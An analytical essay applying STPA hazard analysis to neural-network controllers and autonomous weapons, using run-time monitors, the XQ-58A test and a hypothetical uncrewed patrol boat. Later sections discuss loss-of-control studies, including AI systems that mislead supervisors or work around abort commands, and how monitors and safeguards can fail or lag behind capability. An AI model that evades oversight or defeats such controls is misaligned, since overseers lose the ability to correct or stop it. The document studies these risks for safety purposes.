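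If a neural network had aborted the landing, the analyst could record the same unsafe control action and check whether the network received any wind data. But the analyst would have no rule to read, and the network might have aborted for reasons unrelated to the wind.

Some learned models are easier to interpret. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. One warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies using linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so an analyst can see how much each input matters. Another sets insulin doses without a person approving them. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training adjusts it to earn a higher score, or reward. The paper concludes that the steps of STPA still apply to such systems but need adapting, partly because some models are opaque.

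### A filter between the network and the aircraft

Engineers can also accept that they don't understand a network and restrict what it can do. In run-time assurance, a simpler program monitors the system and overrides the network near a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, used STPA to plan a hypothetical flight test of this arrangement, called Have Leash. A neural network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed leader, and a monitor would keep the wingman away from the leader and inside the permitted airspace. It would work as follows:

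1. The network reads the positions and motion of both aircraft and proposes a command for pitch, roll, yaw and speed.
2. The monitor calculates whether the command would break a limit.
3. If the command is safe, the monitor passes it on unchanged.
4. If it is unsafe, the monitor sends the closest safe command instead.

In mathematical terms, the monitor chooses the command u that minimises

‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i

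Here u_des is the network's command and x is the aircraft's state. Each BC combines the remaining safety margin with its rate of change, so the aircraft may approach a limit quickly when it is far away but only slowly when it is close.

A simplified version for the patrol boat might cap its speed towards the edge of its permitted area at one-tenth of the remaining distance per second. If the network commands 8 metres per second when the boat is 100 metres from the edge, the cap is 10, and the command passes unchanged. At 50 metres the cap is 5, so the monitor sends 5. This assumes that the boat can slow down instantly. A real boat that needs 60 metres to stop cannot stop before the edge from 50 metres away. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the monitor to keep the aircraft out of any state from which no available command could prevent a violation.

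Other monitors switch to a prepared manoeuvre instead of adjusting the command. Have Leash would also use a separate envelope monitor, which would hand control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft exceeded limits such as those on speed or angle of attack. The pilot could take over at any time.

### Unsafe commands from the network and the monitor

The analysis found similar unsafe control actions for the network and the monitor:

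| Type | Neural network | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | A command that would cause a collision, loss of control, departure from the airspace or harm to the pilot or aircraft | A command that does any of these, or that exceeds the envelope limits and ends the test |
| Not given | No command, because of a fault | No command when the aircraft needs one to stay clear of the leader or inside the airspace |
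| Badly timed | A command too early or too late, out of step with the aircraft | A command too late, because its clock is wrong or the calculation takes too long |

The two lists of causes are much less alike. Hobbs and colleagues give only one reason the network might issue an unsafe command, which is training that did not consider the safety constraints. They give nine for the monitor. Part of this difference probably comes from the study's focus on the monitor, and they describe the tables as work in progress. But some difference is also to be expected, because engineers can write down how the monitor works but not how the network does.

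Several of the nine causes would not exist without the monitor. Someone might enter the wrong airspace boundary. The monitor might send a speed in feet per second to equipment that uses knots, which would make the aircraft fly about 70 percent faster than intended. Its calculations also leave out jet wash, the turbulent air behind the engines, so it might avoid a collision by turning the wingman into the leader's jet wash, which could cause a loss of control.

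The analysis also found that the monitor might provide no protection if the pilot switches it off and on again when the wingman is already too close to the leader, because there may be no safe command. The envelope monitor, by contrast, could hand over control unnecessarily because of sensor noise near a limit, and a wrong status display could leave the pilot unaware that it has done so.

A monitor is therefore another controller to analyse. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems with machine learning, recommends repeating the analysis whenever engineers add a controller.

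Have Leash would take place in daylight and good weather, with a pilot aboard and no enemy. In combat, an enemy could use false navigation signals to mislead the monitor on an armed aircraft, and could mislead the patrol boat's area check in the same way.

### The XQ-58A flight test

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, under the control of neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Bowers, a flight test engineer, and Thomas applied STPA before the flight. They treated the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the protections around it could handle any behavior.

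Those protections included software that clipped each command to a permitted range, a mechanism that disabled the network if the aircraft exceeded speed or altitude limits, and a remote pilot who could take over. Bowers and Thomas found weaknesses in all three:

- The command limiters checked each command separately, so they would not stop a dangerous combination of commands that were each within limits. They also ignored earlier commands, so the network could have rocked the aircraft back and forth in ever larger swings.
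- The team could not easily change the limits that triggered the automatic cutoff, or test the cutoff without flying the aircraft to its real limits.
- The remote pilot's display showed when "autonomy mode" was on, but this did not always mean that the network was flying the aircraft.

MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* gives the abstract of Bowers and Thomas's 2023 paper on the same work. According to the abstract, confusion over whether the pilot or the software was in control could have been catastrophic. The team also found new risks in a scripted manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe, which levelled the aircraft and steadied its speed before giving control to the pilot. Presumably this could go wrong if, for example, the aircraft was turning to avoid something when the manoeuvre began.

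This is some of the better evidence for using STPA with learned controllers. The aircraft was real, and the team had already completed the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, so STPA's findings added to theirs. However, as in Montes's comparison, STPA also involved extra time, with three sessions that took 11 days, including training.

The four findings concern the equipment and people around the network and don't explain what the network itself would do. STPA seems most useful for these surroundings when the controller is opaque. An engineer can correct a misleading display without knowing how the network works internally. But the aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team had to deal with some of the problems through test procedures. Bowers and Thomas recommend doing the STPA during design.

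### Testing in place of explanation

Engineers can learn more about a network's behaviour by testing it under many conditions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of STPA built around such tests. A US Army contract on machine learning in weapons systems funded the work, but the example is an unarmed drone delivering packages in a simulated forest.

A single network flies the whole mission, so there is no internal control structure to draw. The analysts instead divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They treated "avoid the obstacle" as a control action and looked for STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The network issues no separate command to avoid an obstacle, so the analysts had to decide from its flight path whether it had avoided the obstacle too late or too weakly.

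They flew the simulated drone past a tree in increasing wind, apparently 20 times at each level:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Even without wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which its perfect success rate does not show. This is a good reason to judge a network against safety constraints as well as by whether it completes its task.

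Senczyszyn and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. One failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 25 percent, and even 20 successes in a row cannot rule out a rate above 10 percent.

The tests also can't cover every combination of conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues list eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, delays, fog and moving obstacles. Testing five levels of each in every combination would require 390,625 sets of conditions, or about 7.8 million flights at 20 flights per set. The published tests vary only the wind and the arrangement of trees. They show that failures become more common in wind, but not which part of the network's reasoning goes wrong. The researchers acknowledge that true causal understanding remains limited.

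Their remedy was to train the network further in stronger winds and penalise it for flying too close to obstacles. They have not yet published the results.

### Systems that change themselves during use

Engineers can freeze a neural network after training so that it stops changing, though it remains opaque. Self-adaptive systems change their own settings or structure during use, whether or not they contain a neural network.

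*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work, and a managing system, which changes how the managed system does it. The managing system has its own control loop, whose components monitor conditions, analyse them, plan a change and carry it out. These components share a store of knowledge about the managed system and its surroundings, which serves as their process model.

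An analyst then classifies each kind of change by its effect on safety. The patrol boat examples here are invented:

| Type | What the managing system may do | Patrol boat example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make changes that do not affect safety functions | Compress old log files |
| I | Choose among options that are safe in all conditions | Switch between two approved ways of saving power |
| II | Choose among options that are safe only in certain conditions | Ignore more small radar echoes in rough seas |
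| III | Create options that nobody has shown to be safe in advance | Adjust its own target recognition during a patrol |

The radar example shows why the managing system needs its own analysis. In rough seas, ignoring small echoes removes false contacts caused by waves. If the sea becomes calm but the managing system's record of the conditions is out of date, the radar keeps ignoring small echoes, and the mission software receives no report of a small fishing boat in the danger zone. An analyst who looked only at the managed system could find that the radar might miss the boat, but would have no reason to ask what had changed the setting.

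Type III changes are harder to control because the system has to evaluate new options while it is running. Diemert and Weber ask the analyst to consider whether the system might fail to switch to a safe configuration when it can't find an acceptable option. For the patrol boat, even choosing a safe configuration is difficult, because locking the gun is not always safe.

Diemert and Weber tried the method on a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, and found 8, 29 and 45 unsafe control actions respectively. In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down, but the vehicle's information about how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so it chooses too high a speed and collects bad data. The examples show that analysts can use the method, but Diemert and Weber did not test whether it finds more than ordinary STPA or whether different analysts would get similar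 results. The method assumes that the managing system has separate components for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. A neural network that continually retrains itself may not have these separate components.

### Training and updates as control loops

Many of the decisions that shape a learned controller are made before it goes into use. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning and found that 29 modelled only the system in operation. An analyst who does the same can find that a network misidentifies fishing boats, but not that its training images included hardly any of them.

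Qi and colleagues propose drawing control loops for preparing the data, training the model, evaluating it and deploying it. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) gives a clear example from the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, involving software that looks for signs of trouble in managers' weekly reports. In the loop for adjusting the model, the developer is the controller, the criteria for adjustment are the control action, and the training results are the feedback. The developer's process model includes the required and actual rates of false alarms.

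The same approach could work for the patrol boat's target recognition:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback | How the action could be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | Choose and label training images | Reports of misidentified vessels | The team leaves out fishing boats at night |
| Developers | Set the training goals | Training results | The goals penalise missed attackers but not false alarms |
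| Test team | Approve or reject a version | Trial results | The team approves a version after testing it on images much like the training set |
| Headquarters | Install or withdraw an update | Incident reports from patrols | Headquarters withdraws a faulty version too late |

Crombie and Byrne set separate requirements for false alarms and missed risks. For a given model, lowering the threshold at which the patrol boat's software labels vessels hostile usually means fewer missed attackers but more false alarms. Drawing the control loop shows that a developer may be setting this trade-off, perhaps without the commander knowing.

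Qi and colleagues also extend the diagram to the layers inside a neural network, which seems less useful. One of their unsafe control actions is a network layer that extracts too little information from an image, which is a design flaw rather than a command. One of their causes is that the model does not generalise well enough, which largely restates the problem. They rate their method as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but also more expensive and complex, and give no independent assessment of its results.

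Updates can also make a sound safeguard inadequate. *Loss of control* usually refers to people becoming unable to direct or stop an AI system, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA to study how this could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies a related hazard, in which safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. It proposes a constraint that requires detecting the mismatch and then either strengthening the safeguards or restricting the model. Suppose an update lets the patrol boat recognise and engage targets at 6 kilometres instead of 3, but the danger-zone check still covers only 3. The new software and the old check both work as specified, but the outer 3 kilometres of the line of fire are not checked.

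### What a monitor can check before a weapon fires

Run-time assurance depends on limits that a simple program can calculate. Of the four conditions for the patrol boat's "permit fire" command, some fit this requirement much better than others:

| Condition | What a simple monitor could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| In permitted area | The boat's position against a chart | False navigation signals |
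| Authorisation valid | The approval record and the time | A change that would have led the commander to withdraw approval |
| Danger zone clear | Radar contacts against the line of fire | People the sensors cannot detect |
| Target hostile | No single measurement | Surrender, hostages or mistaken identity |

The monitor can calculate how a turn will change the distance between two aircraft, but there is no comparable number for whether a crew is surrendering. Engineers could train a second neural network to judge this and let it veto the first, but the second network would be just as hard to explain. If both learned from similar images, they might also make the same mistakes.

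The monitor must also have a safe action to fall back on. The Have Leash monitor can make a turn slightly gentler, but a monitor on a gun can only allow or block a shot, and holding fire can also be hazardous.

One reply is that commanders can avoid much of this judgement by limiting where, when and at what a weapon may fire. For example, the boat might be allowed to fire only at objects approaching a guarded ship at more than 200 metres per second. No fishing boat moves that fast, and a missile has no crew who could surrender. The monitor can measure speed and direction, so a simple check replaces much of the judgement about the target.

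Limits on place and time can work together in a similar way. If a patrol has confirmed that there are no civilian vessels within 20 kilometres of an area, and none in the region can travel faster than 40 kilometres per hour, the area should stay clear for 30 minutes. A monitor can then withdraw permission to fire when the 30 minutes are up, without having to recognise any vessels. Someone still has to judge that the area is clear, but the monitor can enforce the time limit.

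This reply is convincing for some weapons, particularly those that defend against missiles over open sea, but it depends on the measurements separating lawful targets from everything else. The Patriot battery in 2003 had criteria for the type of target, and a descending Tornado met them. The limits help much less for a boat that may fire at small crewed vessels in a busy strait. A ferry may pass every few minutes, so the area would never stay clear for long, and the seized fishing boat with hostages below deck could meet the limits on place, time and type of target.

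## Systems that decide without human intervention

An operator on shore can still refuse the patrol boat a target or abort an attack. Suppose the navy instead sends the boat out for six hours under radio silence, so that an enemy cannot jam its link or trace its signals. The control structure keeps its six levels, but during that time no commands or feedback pass between the upper three (headquarters, the commander and the operator) and the software and equipment on board.

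Militaries have a practical reason to want such weapons. According to CSIS, today's uncrewed systems depend on a continuous link to an operator, and most become useless when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. CSIS is inconsistent about how close anyone is to removing that dependence. It describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous, but also writes that nobody has yet fielded a system that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike.

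### What people can still control

During the silent patrol, the operator can't approve a target, abort an attack or make the gun safe. The commander can't end the patrol early or withdraw the authority to fire. If headquarters changes the rules of engagement, the boat won't receive the new ones until it comes home.

The lower half of the control structure still works. The mission software, fire control and the safe-and-arm mechanism keep their own sensors and commands, so an analyst can examine "permit fire" in the same 16 contexts as before. But the people above them now have to impose every limit before the boat leaves. They do this through five decisions:

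| Decision before launch | Who makes it | What they need to know | How it could be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Designers and testers | How the software behaves in the conditions it will meet | They give it no way to recognise a surrender |
| Target limits | Headquarters | What else in the strait fits the description | "Small fast boats" also covers the coastguard |
| Area | Headquarters | Who will be there during the patrol | A ferry company reopens a route |
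| Duration | The commander | How long the information will stay accurate | The patrol outlasts a ceasefire |
| Deployment | The commander | All of the above, and the threat to the guarded ships | The boat enters crowded waters, or stays in port while a ship needs it |

An analyst can apply the four types of unsafe control action to each of these, but the contexts now extend into the future. It is unsafe for the mission software to permit fire if the danger zone is not clear at that moment, but it is unsafe for the commander to start a six-hour patrol if anyone the software cannot recognise will enter the area before the patrol ends. In Thomas's notation, one entry would be (commander, provided, start patrol, a ceasefire could take effect before the boat returns). The commander cannot observe a future ceasefire, so the safety constraint has to require a shorter patrol or a way to recall the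 boat.

A recall may be possible even under radio silence, because the boat can listen without transmitting. Headquarters could broadcast a command but would receive no feedback. The broadcast would help with a ceasefire, which headquarters would know about, but not with a surrendering crew, whom only the boat could see. An enemy might also jam or imitate the broadcast.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016, Center for a New American Security) divides control over an unsupervised system into the operator's ability to predict its behavior, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it fails. After the boat leaves, nobody on shore can correct it until it returns, so safety depends on the predictions people made beforehand and on whatever limits the boat can enforce on itself. Run-time assurance can enforce only the limits that a simple program can calculate.

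### Feedback that arrives after the shot

When the boat returns, people can read its records, compare them with reports from other ships, and change the software or the limits for the next patrol. This closes the control loop, but only from one patrol to the next, so it can't prevent the boat from killing someone by mistake on the first patrol.

This feedback is easy to lose. An attack drone that explodes loses its records unless it has already transmitted them. The patrol boat's log might read "hostile vessel destroyed" whether the vessel was an attacker or a ferry, because the software that chose the target also writes the entry. An analyst should therefore look for feedback from a source independent of the weapon, such as a search of the wreck or a harbour's list of missing vessels.

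If a navy starts 30 silent patrols a day and needs ten days to investigate a suspicious sinking, 300 more patrols will begin before it knows whether the software was at fault. It could suspend the patrols during the investigation, but that would leave the ships they guard unprotected.

### A time budget for the abort command

Even with an open link, an operator may be unable to intervene in time. Suppose the patrol boat launches a small attack drone and an operator supervises it by video. The video takes 2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 12 seconds to recognise a problem and decide what to do, and the command takes 2 seconds to travel back. An abort therefore takes 16 seconds. If a fishing boat drifts alongside the target 10 seconds before impact, the abort command arrives 6 seconds after impact.

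An abort can work only if

T_data + T_decide + T_command < T_left

where T_left is the time between the event that should stop the attack and the impact. On a 60-second flight, the operator can respond to anything that happens in the first 44 seconds but to nothing that happens in the last 16. If the drone also needs 3 seconds to steer away, the last 19 seconds are out of reach.

These figures assume that the operator is watching one drone. If five drones need attention at once and the operator deals with them in turn, the last abort takes 2 + (5 × 12) + 2 = 64 seconds, which is longer than the flight. A better radio would save at most 4 of those seconds. More time is not always enough either, since the Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute but no information they could have used to correct their computer.

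A control structure shows who has the authority to abort but not how long the command takes, so the diagram would look the same whether it took 1 second or 64. An analyst can fix this by writing beside the arrow how long the command takes and how long the situation is likely to allow. If the command takes longer than the situation allows, the operator is responsible for aborting the attack but cannot do so in time. Training is unlikely to close a gap of this size. The designers would have to let the drone break off by itself, slow its approach, or rule out attacks where a bystander could arrive in the last 16 seconds.

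Approvals have the same problem. When the operator's approval reaches the weapon, the information it was based on is 16 seconds old, and a fishing boat moving at 5 metres per second has travelled 80 metres. On the silent patrol, if the commander's information was an hour old at departure, it is seven hours old by the end, and the same fishing boat could have travelled 126 kilometres. The patrol boat's sensors provide current data throughout, but only the software can use it.

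### One flaw across a fleet

Scharre argues that the main danger of autonomous weapons is how much harm one could do before anyone stops it. He calls this its damage potential, which depends on the task, the surroundings and the time between a failure and its correction. If a weapon needs approval before each attack, a person can stop it by refusing the next one. At worst, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may have the same flaw and could fail at the same time.

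Suppose a navy has 20 patrol boats at sea each day, and each has a 1 percent chance of attacking a ferry that day. Either way the average is 0.2 wrong attacks a day, but the pattern depends on whether the boats fail separately:

| Cause of the error | Typical result | Chance that all 20 boats attack a ferry on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Each boat errs independently | One wrong attack about every five days | Practically zero |
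| One condition misleads every boat | Twenty wrong attacks about every 100 days | 1 in 100 |

In the fleet with independent errors, the navy could investigate after the first sinking and perhaps prevent the next. In the fleet with a shared flaw, all 20 sinkings might happen before the navy learned of the first. An official who saw only the average would think the two fleets equally safe.

People can also share flaws. The two F-15 pilots who shot down the Black Hawks had seen the same few pictures of Army helicopters, and Patriot crews across the region had the same training. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes in war and sometimes commit atrocities. But a commander can usually tell human crews to stop, and different crews tend to notice different things, whereas 20 copies of a program will respond to the same input in the same way.

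Some remedies work without a link. The navy could load each boat with ammunition for one engagement, send out two boats before the other 18, or run different recognition software on half the fleet. An analyst using STPA would arrive at the staggered launch by treating "launch the fleet" as a control action and asking whether headquarters might give that command before getting feedback from the first boats. The analyst has to include the whole fleet in the diagram, because the command would not appear in an analysis of a single boat.

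Scharre reasons from general principles and from the theory that accidents in complex, tightly connected systems can never be wholly prevented. He gives good reasons to expect rare but very large accidents. He assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions, so his argument applies even to well-made weapons.

### Is the software just another controller?

Supporters of STPA can argue that autonomy changes very little, because the method never required a human controller. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* adds that an AI system can appear twice in the same control structure, once as the controller of a process and once as a process that its developers and supervisors control.

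This argument holds for finding hazards. Bowers and Thomas did not know what the networks that flew the XQ-58A would do, but they still found real weaknesses around them. The argument is less convincing for removing hazards. An analyst can write that the boat must not fire at a surrendering crew, but the constraint is useful only if something enforces it. The operator could enforce it on the supervised boat, but only the software can on the silent patrol. STPA can show that we need evidence that the software will do so, but that evidence has to come from testing.

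The opposing view, based on that gap, is that autonomy needs a new kind of assurance, such as the third category Spayne and colleagues propose for equipment that exercises its own judgement. *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) takes this view further. It assesses the risks of an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's.

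Their study used two methods from human factors research instead of STPA. In Work Domain Analysis–Broken Nodes, analysts map a system's purposes, functions and equipment, then suppose that each item on the map fails. In Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork–Broken Links, they map the connections among tasks, people, machines and information, then suppose that each connection breaks. The results fell into five categories:

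- sub-optimal performance
- goal alignment, or whether the AGI pursues the goals people intended
- super-intelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement, a term that usually refers to people losing abilities because they rely on AI

Salmon and colleagues concluded that existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but that the other four categories needed new controls. They found that conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence. The controls they propose apply to the AGI's developers, the AGI itself and the system of people and organisations around it.

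Much of this would fit in an STPA. Developers are controllers, and a badly chosen goal is a flaw in a control algorithm. A system that can mislead its supervisors or work around their commands is harder to handle. A control structure can include commands that aren't followed, so an analyst could record that the aircraft ignores an abort. But the usual remedies, such as better feedback or a second supervisor, depend on the controlled system not trying to defeat them. The analyst would have to treat such a system as an adversary, as the STPA Handbook recommends for an enemy attacking from outside.

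The study shows that a structured method can identify such risks before the aircraft exists, but not how likely they are. Nobody has compared the results with an STPA of the same aircraft, so it is unknown whether STPA would have missed these risks. The patrol boat needs no general intelligence, so its problems are closer to the performance category. Existing processes may be less adequate even for these problems than Salmon and colleagues suggest, because a network's judgement of targets is hard to test.

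### Studies of losing control of AI

STAMP emphasizes inadequate control, which makes it a natural choice for people worried about losing control of AI. The 2025 study on factors leading to loss of control starts from a simple loop with a single controller. For each part of the loop, from the control algorithm and process model to the sensors, actuators and delays, it lists features of AI that could make that part inadequate. Analysts can use the list as prompts. The study's example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

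The researchers set clear limits on their work. It covers systems in operation, does not address alignment, and leaves open whether the approach would apply to AI as capable as people or more so. They also name four kinds of system that they have not yet fully addressed. Each has a military counterpart:

| Case the 2025 study leaves for later | Military example | Difficulty for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
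| Several AI agents | A drone swarm | The number of combined commands grows very quickly |
| AI that modifies its own training or structure | A drone that adjusts its target recognition in flight | The diagram may be out of date before the mission ends |
| No single controller | Drones that divide targets among themselves | A constraint may belong to no one in particular |
| Controllers that combine people and AI | A pilot working with an uncrewed wingman | It may be unclear which of them made a decision |

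STPA-Teaming helps with some of the difficulties of analyzing a drone team, but ten drones with two commands each already have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. The method also requires the analyst to know who is on the team. If drones can join, drop out or reassign targets among themselves, it is unclear which controller should enforce a rule such as "no more than one drone attacks each vehicle". The designers could make one drone the leader, which restores a single controller but gives the enemy a more valuable target.

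The AI safety literature distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing the system properly. A weapon that nobody can recall fits neither description very well, because its commander gives up control knowingly and temporarily, expecting the limits set beforehand to hold.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) studies a generic AI company that lets AI agents write code and change its internal systems. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. One concern is that monitoring may lag 30 minutes behind agents that act much faster. The abort button has the same problem on a shorter timescale, but nobody can reverse a shot, whereas the company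 can sometimes reverse a bad change to its code.

The researchers combined STPA with two related methods. In one, they compiled a description of the company's intended controls from published safety frameworks and regulations, then searched it for gaps. They found a named controller with authority to expand an AI system's use, but none with authority to reduce it or responsibility for pausing it. They acknowledge that the company might well have such people without disclosing them. A navy could check its orders for the same imbalance, since an officer who can extend a patrol area needs a counterpart who can shrink it or keep the fleet in port.

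The third method is to look for safeguards that weaken through small variations in everyday work. For the patrol boat, six-hour patrols might become seven and then nine because crews are short of time and nothing has gone wrong. Each extension looks minor, but it makes the information behind the launch decision older. An STPA of the six-hour patrol would not cover this unless the analyst asked who could change the duration and what they would check before doing so.

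Both studies are demonstrations. The 2026 researchers worked from public documents and expect other analysts to draw different structures and find different hazards. They also note that no catastrophic loss of control has ever occurred, so its probability cannot be calculated from past cases. The evidence that STPA transfers is therefore strongest for one AI controller with a known set of commands and weakest for the groups of adaptable machines that several militaries hope to use.

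### What law and policy ask of people

International discussions have similarly moved from defining the technology to asking what people must control. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross. According to the report, the core problem is that the weapon's surroundings trigger it, so the person who activates it does not know or choose exactly what it will hit, when or where.

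They conclude that the law requires the user to control an autonomous weapon well enough to be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and to limit them as necessary. They recommend combining three kinds of measure:

| Measure | Examples | On the silent patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon's use | Type of target, task, area, time, effects, fail-safe mechanisms | They hold if the boat can apply them itself |
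| Control of the environment | Using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out | It holds while someone keeps the area clear |
| Human–machine interaction | Supervising the weapon and intervening | None after launch |

The boat loses the third kind of measure, so it has to rely more on the other two. In open sea, those might be enough. In a busy strait, the navy would have to close the shipping lane for six hours, which would defeat the purpose of guarding merchant ships there. STPA and these legal measures work well together because the lawyer can specify how much certainty an attack requires, and the analyst can trace which controls are supposed to provide it.

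American policy sets a less specific standard. The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often say it does. The directive instead requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. A commander's judgement before launch might therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody could stop the weapon afterwards.

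The standard may be changing. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo on AI in January 2026 "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. But *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), published that summer, describes the requirement as still part of the directive, though not clearly defined. The presidential order to update the directive set a deadline of 3 September 2026, so a later version may have replaced the 2023 wording.

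That order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI adopted by national security agencies to be "controllable". It defines this as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition resembles a STAMP control loop, which has both feedback and a command, but it sets no time limit for the correction. The silent patrol would fail the test if the correction had to come during the attack, but might pass if changing the software before the next patrol were enough.

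The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. In a control structure, this means the supplier cannot shut a weapon down, which could protect a unit under fire. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous flaw has to persuade the military to act, so the analyst should check that someone in the military has the authority to act quickly.

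A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 is more specific. Liang reports that it would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms, records of how the weapon selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill. Read literally, the bill would rule out the silent patrol. But the supervised drone would appear to comply because its operator can send an abort command, even though that command is useless in the last 16 seconds. A stronger rule would require evidence that the command works in the time available.

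Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, that policymakers should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. In this view, people are always in control because they design the weapon, assign its mission and decide when and where to use it. Deveraux quotes Air Force officer Joseph Chapa, who wrote that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

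Deveraux finds that the 2023 directive sets out how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little guidance on using them. The monograph proposes four pillars. Certification would require training for the people who plan for and use the weapons. Authority would set out what a commander must do before launch, without reserving every decision for very senior officers. Restrictions would limit targets and situations, mostly through a checklist for each mission. Accountability would require investigations when something goes wrong, and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one for aviation.

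An STPA analyst could use most of this, since the pillars give names, duties and feedback to the upper levels of the control structure. Deveraux is also right that a decision made before launch can be a real exercise of judgement. But the claim that people are always in control confuses authority with control. The commander of the silent patrol has full authority when the boat leaves, but then gets no feedback and can give no orders. Six hours later, the commander may be responsible for an attack that no one on shore could have foreseen or stopped.

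Deveraux supports the argument by citing weapons that militaries have long used without direct supervision, including mines. The use of mines shows that armies have accepted losing control of a weapon after deployment. However, the directive expressly excludes mines, and their history gives little reassurance about leaving a weapon in place after the people around it change.

### Whether people should delegate the decision

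Even if engineers solved all of these problems and the patrol boat recognised surrender and hostages as well as a careful officer would, some people would still object to letting it decide whom to kill. The Congressional Research Service reports that non-governmental organisations are asking for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Boulanin and colleagues note that ethics may require limits beyond those in law, particularly for weapons that target people.

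An STPA cannot settle this disagreement, because its result depends on the list of losses the stakeholders write at the start. If they add L-5, "a machine kills a person without a human having decided on that death", every shot the silent boat fires at a crewed vessel risks a loss, and the analysis leads to a constraint forbidding such shots. Without L-5, an analyst who follows the method just as correctly could find the same shots acceptable.

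Writers on AI have a similar disagreement about loss of control. According to the 2025 study, most treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm (in STPA terms, a hazard), while one view counts it as a harm in itself, whatever follows (a loss). Engineering evidence could show that a hazard rarely leads to harm, but not that something people value for its own sake is worthless.

STPA also does not settle whether machines that make fewer mistakes than soldiers should replace them, as a supporter of autonomous weapons might argue, because it gives no error rates for machines or people. Even reliable rates would persuade only those who think that the number of deaths is all that matters. The 2025 researchers likewise say their work is meant to help people reason about controlling existing AI systems, not to decide whether anyone should build or deploy more capable ones.

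Arguments about whether to permit autonomous weapons often rest on facts that an analyst can check. Someone may accept such a weapon on condition that an operator can abort its attack, that it stays away from civilians, or that its designers will learn from its mistakes. If aborting takes 16 seconds and the attack lasts 10, the first condition is not met, and anyone who relied on it has to find another justification or withdraw their approval.
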